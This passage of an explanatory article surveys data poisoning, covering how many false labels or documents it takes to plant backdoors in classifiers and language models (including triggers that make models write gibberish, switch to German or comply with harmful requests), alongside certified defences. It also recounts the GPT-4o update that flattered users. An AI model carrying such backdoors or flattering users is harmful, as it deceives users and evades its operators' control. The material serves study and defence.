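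To find the minimum, the attacker first chooses the weights the chatbot should end up with. At those weights, the clean data would pull training back towards an unpoisoned solution. The attacker calculates this pull and looks for the smallest set of flips that exactly cancels it.

Suppose length is the only feature and the attacker must cancel a pull of 12 units. If flipping three particular pairs contributes 6, 4 and 2 units, and every other flip contributes 1, the attacker needs three flips instead of the 12 it would take using only the weakest pairs. With thousands of features, the flips must cancel the pull in every feature at once. No known method efficiently finds the best combination in every large case, and some targets may be impossible to reach however many labels the attacker flips.

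A lower limit is much easier to calculate. If the pull has size G and no flip contributes more than B, the attacker needs at least G / B flips. With G = 20 and B = 0.2, that is 100. Reaching this limit requires all the flips to act in the same direction. Yang and colleagues also prove that no attack with K flips can cancel the pull if

G² > B² × (K + μ × K × (K − 1))

where μ, between 0 and 1, is the greatest similarity in direction between any two flips. With μ = 0.1, this rules out attacks of up to 311 flips in the same example. With μ = 1, it gives the earlier limit of 100. Because μ is a maximum, two nearly identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset are enough to remove most of the extra protection that the formula can prove.

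Yang and colleagues developed two search methods. One uses lattice algorithms to look for the smallest set of flips, and the other repeatedly adds the flip that best matches the remaining pull. On 50 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences, both methods found the same seven flips. The first took 0.69 seconds and the second took 0.00014 seconds. But the researchers had created the target by flipping those seven labels themselves, so they knew that a solution existed. An attacker who starts with a desired behaviour can't be sure that any set of flips would produce it.

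Kusaka and colleagues' method for reducing the number of flips, mentioned earlier, first allows fractional changes to labels. This turns the problem into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation that computers can solve at large scale. The method then rounds the result to whole flips, so the attack may miss its target slightly. In simulations, it began to save flips when there were about five times as many pairs as features.

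They also prove that adding features to a model, while keeping the information in the existing ones, can never reduce the minimum cost of reaching the same target. The savings given earlier for the dataset of 73,907 comparisons fit this pattern, falling from 13.4% with 3,072 features to 10.6% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 5,120. The proof gives one theoretical reason why larger models might be harder to poison, but it assumes that the features stay fixed during training.

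Real chatbots usually change their features as they learn, so the effect of a flip depends on the stage of training, and the calculated number is no longer a guaranteed minimum. Ordinary users also lack the necessary access, so these calculations are most useful to an operator who wants to know what a dishonest insider or labelling contractor could do.

### A shift without an attacker

Honest votes can also move a chatbot in an unwanted direction. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this behaviour to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

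OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

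OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its standard evaluations did not measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the update, so it was poorly suited to revealing a bias in those votes.

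As far as anyone knows, none of the votes in this case were poisoned, so an operator cannot assume that an attacker caused every shift that follows retraining on votes. How much the votes contributed is unknown, because the update also changed how the chatbot used memory and newer data, and neither statement gives the weight of the new signal or compares versions trained with and without it.

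## Whether larger training sets dilute poisoned labels

Large services collect far more labels than small ones, but this protects them from poisoning only if an attack's success depends on the fraction of labels that are poisoned. An attacker would then need 100 times as many false labels to skew a training set 100 times as large. If success depends on the number of poisoned labels instead, the same few hundred false votes would work on a training set of any size.

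Two experiments would separate these hypotheses. Increasing N with the poison count fixed should weaken the attack only if the fraction matters, while increasing N with the fraction fixed should strengthen it only if the count matters. Many studies run neither experiment. For example, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the share of poisoned texts from 0.5% to 10% and kept all other settings the same. The backdoor's success rate on a hate-speech dataset rose from 0 to 60%. The count and the fraction rise together in a training set of fixed size, so this result fits both hypotheses.

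### A majority vote that fits both hypotheses

An invented classifier illustrates how each hypothesis can be right. Suppose it sorts inputs into types and gives every input of a type the label that most training examples of that type have. The clean data holds N examples. A share p of them belong to the type the attacker cares about, and a share q of those have the correct label. The type therefore has qpN correct labels and (1 − q)pN wrong ones. An attacker who inserts k more wrong labels wins the vote when

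(1 − q)pN + k > qpN, or k > (2q − 1)pN

With p = 1% and q = 0.95, that takes just over 90 false labels at N = 10,000 and just over 9,000 at N = 1,000,000. If the clean data contains no examples of the type, p is zero and one false label is enough at any N.

| Clean examples of the target type | False labels needed at N = 10,000 | False labels needed at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | 91 | 9,001 |
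| 100 examples, whatever N is | 91 | 91 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The middle row describes a service that grows only by adding other kinds of content. Its training set becomes 100 times larger but gains no honest labels on the target type, so the attack needs as many false labels as before. In this classifier, increasing N raises the number of false labels needed only if it adds honest labels on similar inputs.

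The SpamBayes example works the same way. Lowering the score of "refinance" from 0.80 to 0.50 took 66 inserted messages when the training set held 2,000. With 200,000 messages in the same proportions, it would take 6,522. But if a word occurs in no clean message, a single inserted message labelled "not spam" lowers its adjusted score from the neutral 0.50 to 0.25, whatever the size of the training set.

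### How much poison the best possible method can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit on the fraction of poisoned examples that a learning method can tolerate. In their model, an attacker can replace each training example with probability η, choosing both the new input and its label. Once η reaches ε / (1 + ε), no learning method can guarantee an error rate below ε, however many examples it has. For instance, a method can guarantee an error rate below 10% only if the attacker controls less than about 9.1% of the examples.

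Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version of the proof. Suppose two possible rules agree on a common input and disagree on a rare one, which makes up a share ε of all inputs. The attacker submits the rare input with the wrong label at every opportunity. Correctly labelled copies arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε and wrongly labelled copies at a rate of η. These rates are equal when η = ε / (1 + ε), so the training data looks the same whichever rule is true, and collecting more of it doesn't help.

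This is the majority vote again, with every honest label correct (q = 1). In this case, pN false labels produce a tie and make up pN / (N + pN) = p / (1 + p) of the data.

Kearns and Li also proved that an operator can limit the damage by picking, from a finite set of candidate rules that includes the true one, the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. With a large enough sample, that rule's error rate will very probably be below ε as long as η is less than ε / 4. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while N grows, η shrinks towards zero, and so does this bound on the error rate. With 1,000 poisoned examples in a million, η is 0.1% and the bound is about 0.4%.

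A larger training set therefore dilutes an indiscriminate attack, at least under this idealised method, but it may give no protection against a targeted one. If a spammer's own mail makes up less than 0.4% of all mail, the filter could pass all of that spammer's messages and still meet the guarantee.

Later work has lowered the guaranteed error by a constant factor, but that error still depends on η, the fraction of examples poisoned. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), the lowest error a method with fixed verdicts can guarantee is about η / (1 − η), and a method that partly randomises its verdicts can get close to half that. With 1% of examples poisoned, these are about 1% and 0.5%.

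Random errors are much easier to overcome. If each label flips with probability η, a rule with a true error rate of R disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + R × (1 − 2η)

As Diochnos explains, the best rule therefore still has the fewest expected disagreements whenever η is below one half. But the differences between rules shrink, so the operator needs more examples to find the best one. In the standard bound, the number grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 when 20% of labels flip and 25 when 40% do. More data helps against random flips even if the fraction of flipped labels stays the same, but it reliably helps against an attacker who chooses the poison only if the poisoned fraction falls.

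For targeted attacks, the limit also depends on how flexible the classifier is. Theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible way. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) considers an attacker who picks one input and then poisons a fraction η of the data to get it misclassified. If some rule in the family is always right, the best achievable error rate against such attacks is proportional to η × d. When no rule is perfect, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) finds that the attack adds error in proportion to √(η × d), provided the learning method uses randomness. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, 100 times as much data would divide η × d by 100 but √(η × d) by only 10, so dilution still works on noisy data, but more slowly.

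These error rates are averages over naturally occurring inputs, which almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. Errors on inputs with the trigger therefore barely affect the average. A constant number of poisoned examples could plant a backdoor in a classifier trained on any amount of data without contradicting these theorems.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that, for a given input, any defence can tolerate at most on the order of N / n poisoned examples. Here N is the size of the training set, and n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learning method needs to classify that input correctly. If n is 1,000, the limit is about 10 poisoned examples when N is 10,000 and about 1,000 when N is a million, give or take a constant factor.

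The reasoning is that if N / n of the N training examples are poisoned, a sample of n will contain about one poisoned example, so the method can't count on getting a clean sample large enough to learn from.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple problems. In one, the training data consists of m equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated, so a classifier can only memorise them. It needs about m examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input, so the conjectured tolerance is about N / m. That is also the average number of clean copies of the input in the training set, as in the majority vote. They also proved the conjecture for classes whose inputs form round clusters of equal spread.

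The lethal dose differs between inputs because n does. Wang and colleagues note that models usually learn to recognise a handwritten 1 more easily than a 6, 8 or 9, and would therefore expect the 1 to withstand more poison. This may be one reason k* varied so much between notes on X.

If n stays fixed as the training set grows, the conjecture supports the fraction hypothesis. However, the conjecture describes what the best defence could tolerate, and ordinary training may fail with much less poisoning. The attacker in the conjecture can also remove clean examples, which someone casting votes usually cannot do.

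Wang and colleagues also cite a theoretical attack that falls between the two hypotheses. It needs to replace only about √N of the N training examples, provided the outcome the attacker wants already has a reasonable chance of occurring without an attack. Ignoring smaller factors, that is 100 examples (1%) at N = 10,000 and 1,000 examples (0.1%) at N = 1,000,000.

### Why the fraction alone does not predict the damage

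Even when the fraction matters, the same fraction can do very different amounts of harm. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker knew the training data and method, and inserted crafted examples equal to 3% of the clean data. These are the largest rises in error for a linear SVM:

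| Dataset | Rise in test error |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 against 7 and 6 against 9 | under 4 points |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | about 9 points |
| Enron emails, spam against good mail | over 30 points |

The four attacks usually did about equally well on any one dataset, so differences in their success come mainly from the data. According to Suya and colleagues, datasets are harder to poison when the two classes lie far apart, when examples within a class vary little, and when the rules on valid inputs tightly limit what the attacker can submit. For example, a pixel can't be brighter than the maximum, which limits how far one false image can shift the boundary. The researchers proved that these properties protect linear classifiers on idealised bell-shaped data, and found that they largely explain the results on real datasets.

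Classifiers with low error on clean data were not reliably resistant to poisoning. When the team removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, poisoning still raised error by more than 30 percentage points.

The Enron result also shows how far ordinary training falls short of the best possible method. Under Kearns and Li's limit, poison equal to 3% of the clean data need add only about 3 points of error if a perfect rule exists. The SVM's error rose ten times as much because it was trained to minimise the hinge loss, which lets a few extreme examples outweigh many ordinary ones, whereas the theoretical method counts disagreements.

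Suya and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the damage from the best possible attack at a fixed ratio of poison to clean data approaches a constant as the training set size N grows. This supports the fraction hypothesis for indiscriminate attacks on linear models. They consider the Lethal Dose Conjecture too pessimistic for such attacks and point out that n is usually unknown.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general damage to language models by corrupting a share of the training text and measuring how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, but the exponent changed during training and rose with model size.

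If damage depends smoothly on the poisoned fraction, it should normally grow with the square of that fraction, so diluting the poison tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. Dilution can help much less in data with many extreme values. They solved a simplified regression model in which a number h describes how rare extreme values are. Damage in this model grows with the poisoned fraction raised to the power 2 − 2/h when examples far outnumber the model's dimensions, but h / (h + 2) when the two grow together. With h = 3, tenfold dilution cuts the damage by a factor of about 21 in the first case and 4 in the second. An operator who enlarges the model along with the training set may therefore get less protection from the extra data.

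### 250 documents at every model size

The strongest evidence for the count hypothesis comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which planted backdoors in language models. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount. For each combination of model and data, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, making 72 models in all.

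The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Under the fraction hypothesis, if 250 documents were barely enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed more than 5,000.

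k* may not be exactly constant. It lies between 101 and 250 at every size, so it could have risen up to 2.5-fold while the data grew about 22-fold. If k* is proportional to a power of the amount of data, the exponent is at most about 0.3, compared with 1 under the fraction hypothesis.

Model size grew along with the data, which complicates the comparison. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so they may have picked up the backdoor more easily, which would have offset some of the dilution. The attack also worked in the runs with half and double the usual data, which avoid this problem but cover only a fourfold range.

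In a second experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Poisoned examples were less effective when many were in the same batch (the group of examples used for one training step), perhaps because the model then took fewer steps on poisoned data.

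The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Fine-tuning is closer to retraining on feedback, and its datasets were of a more familiar size. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

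A formula fitted to these results implies that 100 times as much data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by about 17%. Other formulas might fit equally well, so this one is only a rough description. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave similar results when the researchers taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. But the design of this test made dilution unlikely. For every poisoned example, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, which the model was taught to refuse. As the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the researchers added harmless instructions that had little to do with either kind of example. This resembles the middle row of the majority-vote table,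 where N grows but the number of relevant clean examples does not.

A smaller test suggests that relevant clean examples have a much larger effect than ordinary ones. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate below 30%, although mixing in nearly 100,000 ordinary English examples had made little difference earlier. The comparison isn't perfect, because the corrective examples came after the poison instead of alongside it, and order also affects the result. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later harmless examples reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

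### When clean data strengthens the poison

More clean data can even make a fixed amount of poison more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with two language models and a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

The network had already learned all ten digits from correct labels. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The training set also contained 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. To see whether the backdoor had spread to digits they had never poisoned, they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of them as 7.

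Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, all without the patch, raised this rate to 60.5%, even though the poison fraction fell from 20% to about 4%. The network classified at most 0.3% of test images without the patch as a 7. These rates are averages over 20 runs. Every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the increase.

The likely reason is that, without clean images, every 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning data has both the patch and the label "7", so the network can learn to label those shapes "7" and largely ignore the patch. When clean images of the same digits are included, only the patch separates the images labelled "7" from the rest, and the network applies what it has learned about the patch to other digits.

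The attack almost always worked on patched images of 0 to 4, with or without the clean data. The clean data therefore broadened the backdoor but was not needed to misclassify the kinds of image the researchers had poisoned.

The effect in language models was larger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Every prompt for these lists mentioned the name Michael. After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. When trained on both sets, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never if it mentioned another name.

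They describe the pattern with a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out:

share = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + m × C))

Here k is the poison count, C is the number of clean examples and m, from 0 to 1, is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples produce a share of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In this formula, the poison count sets the maximum share, and adding similar clean data moves the share closer to that maximum. With only 500 poisoned examples, the share is at most 25%, however much clean data the operator adds.

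The experiments also show the limits of the effect. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. At very low poison fractions, where the average batch held less than one poisoned example, more clean data weakened the attack. For a training set of 30,000 examples, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them were poisoned.

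Nobody seems to have tested whether honest votes can strengthen false ones in this way, but it is plausible for a spam filter. If an attacker votes "not spam" on messages that all carry the same unusual phrase, and the filter has few other messages like them, it may learn that this whole kind of message is acceptable. Honest "spam" reports on similar messages without the phrase would correct that mistake, but they would also leave the phrase as the best explanation for the false votes. An operator who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore underestimate its effect in the full training set.

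### False labels in ordinary classifiers

The language-model results carry over best to content that a classifier has never seen. Trigger phrases are absent from clean data by design, and a new sender's domain or a new product name may be absent too. Until honest users label such content, there are few correct labels to counter the attacker's false ones, however large the training set is. This may also be why 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary examples were enough to teach a chatbot invented financial news.

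The results of the language-model experiments carry over poorly to familiar content. If 2,000 honest users have voted on a spam campaign and 95% of them voted correctly, attackers need more than 1,800 false votes under the majority-vote formula. If the service doubles in size and twice as many people vote on the campaign, attackers need twice as many false votes. The attackers in the language-model experiments also wrote whole training examples, while a false vote changes only a label and so may affect the model less.

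How a classifier learns should also matter. In logistic regression, the score of a group of identical messages settles at the share of them labelled "spam", so doubling both the honest and false labels doesn't change the score. A linear model should therefore mostly follow the fraction hypothesis, with the fraction calculated among similar messages.

Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers can follow the count hypothesis when the attacker inserts exact copies of a target. A tree is equally likely to train on a given false copy whether N is 1,000 or a million. If the training set contains no honest copies of the target, the number of false copies needed to guarantee a majority among the target's nearest neighbours does not depend on N either. These results follow from the algorithms. Dilution would return if an operator increased the leaf size or the number of neighbours as N grew.

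Few experiments can test these predictions. Neither Khan and Abusaqer nor Bhargava and Stamp varied the size of the training set. One of the closest tests is in *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then sort images into categories. *ToxicTextCLIP* kept the poison fraction fixed and enlarged the training set. Attack success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples, then levelled off. If only the fraction mattered, success should have stayed the same. However, training on more data also improves the model, which may have helped it learn the false captions.

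Evidence on preference votes is just as incomplete. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr (2023) in which a backdoor meant to work on any prompt failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Because this threshold is stated only as a percentage, it doesn't show whether a dataset ten times larger would need ten times as many false votes.

In their digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues did something rare: they enlarged an ordinary classifier's training set while keeping the poison count fixed. The result depended on which images they added. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 spread the backdoor to the other digits, but adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered its success rate on those other digits from 9.8% to 6.2%. Both enlarged training sets had the same size, poison count and poison fraction.

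## Proven limits on how few labels can change a prediction

A measured k* is only an upper limit, because a better attack might need fewer labels. Failed attacks with fewer labels can't rule that out, since the attacker may not have tried the right ones. Ruling it out takes a proof. A certified bound is a proven number of poisoned labels that cannot change a given prediction, however the attacker chooses them. If c is the certified bound and a is the size of the smallest attack known to work, then

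c + 1 ≤ k* ≤ a

Both limits have to refer to the same training procedure, target and kind of poison. They can be equal for a simple classifier. For example, with the 15-nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier, k* is exactly 8 flips when all the neighbours agree. For most classifiers, the limits are far apart.

### Bounds for linear classifiers

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can flip training labels and knows that the model is linear, but not how the operator trains it. They define r for each test item as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also puts the item in the class the attacker wants. They then calculate a lower and an upper bound on r. For one handwritten 0, flipping two training labels was enough to let a linear classifier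 label it "4".

Deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof starts from a known hard problem, choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. The training set in the proof has one example per point and one per link, arranged so that the smallest successful attack corresponds to the smallest such choice.

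The smallest number of label flips that changes a prediction, r, is hard to calculate, but it can be bounded from below and above. The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into parts, finding the exact minimum for each part with an optimisation program, and adding up the results. Any set of flips that works on the whole training set also works on each part, so the total can't exceed r. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the target with the attacker's label, training a linear classifier, and counting the original examples it misclassifies. Flipping those examples' labels makes the data fit that classifier, so r can't be larger than the count.

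They then flipped the labels behind the upper bound, retrained and checked whether the target ended up in the attacker's class. These are averages for seven of their 15 datasets:

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 against 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters, D against O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Essays, BERT features | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 | 22% |
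| Emo, BERT features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Tweets, word features | 18,000 | 7.70 | 4,256 | 100% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.2 | 2,542 | 33% |

The bounds are far apart. The average lower bound was below one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets, which makes it almost uninformative there. Even the census dataset's average of 87 flips comes from a minority of targets, since the median was zero and 5% of targets had lower bounds above 500.

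Splitting the data probably explains most of the zeros. BERT, a language model, turns each text into 768 numbers, and a linear classifier with 768 features can usually fit any labels on up to 769 examples, so a part smaller than that needs no flips. The lower bound of 560 for Emo, a text dataset, is therefore puzzling, because the essay data had the same number of examples and features but a lower bound of zero. The paper also lists only 9,025 training examples for Emo when it uses word features, so one of the entries may be wrong.

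A more basic difficulty is that r is not k* for any particular training procedure. Suppose the clean data contains 40 pairs of identical messages with opposite labels. No classifier can fit both labels in a pair, so r includes at least 40 flips to remove these conflicts, even if the pairs are unrelated to the target. Ordinary training would misclassify one message in each pair, and the attacker might need only a few flips. The lower bound on r could then be higher than k*.

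In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues also ran IP-RELABEL, a 2023 method by Yang, Xu and Yu that uses full knowledge of the model, and the results are consistent with this concern. On the loan data, its attacks averaged 42 flips, well under the average lower bound of 111. The two averages don't strictly contradict each other, because IP-RELABEL found attacks for only 60% of the targets, and fewer than half of all targets changed class when the model was retrained.

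The upper bound on r is an upper bound on k* only for targets where retraining worked, because the flips guarantee that a suitable linear classifier exists, but training may produce a different one. On eight datasets, retraining succeeded for at least 93% of targets, and the attack had flipped an average of 13% to 32% of the labels. On the other seven, retraining succeeded for 17% to 61% of targets, and the attack had flipped an average of 0.8% to 11% of the labels. On the census data, flipping two or four times as many labels, with the extra ones chosen at random, sharply reduced accuracy without raising the success rate.

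### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) prove a limit by changing how the operator trains the classifier. The operator splits the training set into parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote. Each poisoned label belongs to one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote on a message, 70 for "spam" and 30 for "not spam". With 19 poisoned labels, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the message is still classified as spam. With 20, the attacker can at most force a tie.

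In general, the certified bound is

c = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. The brackets mean rounding down. Here c is 19 or 20, depending on the tie rule. The proof requires that the same data always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed before training.

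The guarantee depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can add or remove examples, each addition or removal affects one part. A label flip counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part. If the attacker can only flip labels, the operator can assign examples to parts without looking at the labels, and each flip then counts once. All the models can also learn features from the full set of unlabelled examples, since the attacker can't alter those. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, this made a huge difference:

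| Parts | Additions or removals certified (median) | Clean accuracy | Label flips certified (median) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 25 | 90.9% |
| 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 124 | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 392 | 89.0% |

The median is the attack size at which half of all test images are still correctly classified and certified. With 1,000 parts and no shared features, each model trains on about 50 images and the vote is wrong for more than half of the test images, so there is no median.

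For user feedback, the label-flip columns apply to an attacker who can only vote on content already in the training set. A spammer who sends messages and then votes on them adds examples, so the much weaker guarantee for added examples applies. The label-flip proof also assumes that no example appears twice, which is rarely true of bulk spam. Levine and Feizi treat repeated examples separately.

The rise in the median label-flip certificate from 25 with 50 parts to 124 with 250 parts mostly reflects the number of parts, and is not evidence that the classifier became five times as hard to poison. An ensemble of 50 models cannot have a certificate above 25, because 25 changed votes are enough to tie even a unanimous vote. The median of 25 is therefore the highest possible, and the median of 124 is one short of the maximum of 125 for 250 parts.

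The certificate can also cover backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the vote on an input carrying the trigger is equally protected, provided the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) tightens the bound by reusing each example in several models in a structured way. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues is true, certificates of this type are within a constant factor of the best possible, at least when the models use the most data-efficient learning method.

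### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Randomized smoothing keeps the training set whole and adds noise to the labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider a vote among all the classifiers that training could produce if each label flipped independently with probability q. If almost all of them agree about a message, a few more flips by an attacker make little difference. When the winning class has a share p of the vote, no attack with up to

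c = ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q) / q))

label flips, rounded down, can change the result. With p at 99%, this gives 4 flips when q is 0.3 and 80 when q is 0.45. More noise hides the attacker's flips better, but it also makes the classifiers disagree more, which lowers p.

Certifying a large number of flips requires an almost unanimous vote. At q = 0.3, certifying 500 flips by this formula requires that fewer than one vote in 10¹⁴⁷ go to the other class, which nobody could establish by training noisy classifiers and counting their votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them bound the vote mathematically without training the noisy classifiers.

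They tested the method on images of the digits 1 and 7, with 13,007 training examples, and also attacked an ordinary classifier on the same task. The attacker could choose different flips for each test image:

| Label flips | Ordinary classifier: accuracy under attack | Smoothed, q = 0.3: certified accuracy | Smoothed, q = 0.45: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
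| 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% | 75.4% |
| 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.65% | 40.9% | 59.5% |

The percentages for the ordinary classifier are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call their own attacks "quite rudimentary". The percentages for the smoothed classifiers are lower limits. At 500 flips, the version with q = 0.3 is therefore certain to be more accurate than the ordinary classifier under the worst attack. At 100 flips, it is unknown which would be more accurate, because the ordinary classifier might keep 91.6% accuracy against every attack, or an untried attack might push it below 89.2%.

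Smoothing lowers accuracy on clean data, to 94.5% in the paper's highlighted setting, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary classifier. Certified accuracy should also be compared with that of a program that always answers "1", which would be right about half the time on this task no matter how many labels were flipped. At 2,000 flips, the smoothed classifier with q = 0.3 has lower certified accuracy than that program.

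Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier, so both limits apply to the same model. On the two digits, accuracy under attack was less than 10 points above certified accuracy. The gap comes partly from an approximation in the proof, and they expect the true value to be closer to the accuracy under attack.

### Exact results for very wide neural networks

An exact certificate gives k* itself. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first one for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. It relies on how networks behave as their width, the number of units in each layer, grows without limit. In that limit, a network trained with the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular measure of similarity between examples. The researchers can therefore combine the attacker's choice of labels and the training that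 follows into one optimisation problem, whose solution shows whether a given number of flips can change the prediction. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so the method works only for a few hundred labelled examples.

They applied it to networks that classify the items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In one dataset with 20 labelled items, the most robust design, APPNP, had a certified accuracy of 79.1% against a single flipped label, compared with 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for a plain network that ignored the links. Because the certificates are exact, these gaps reflect differences in worst-case robustness, not in how tight the proofs are. But the ranking varied by dataset, with a different design first on each of the three the paper highlights.

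The ranking also depended on whether the attacker had one target or many. With two flips in the citation dataset, APPNP had the best individual certificates, which suit targeted attacks, but another design, SGC, had the best collective certificate, which suits indiscriminate attacks. With four flips, an attacker could change any single prediction, so none had an individual certificate. But different targets required different flips. When the attacker had to choose one set of four for the whole test sample, any set left more than 40% of predictions unchanged for every graph design shown.

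In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) made exact certificates fast enough for standard image datasets. They set the SVM's penalty for training errors so low that every training example gets the same weight, whatever its label. A target's score is then the sum of its similarities to the training examples, each added or subtracted according to that example's label.

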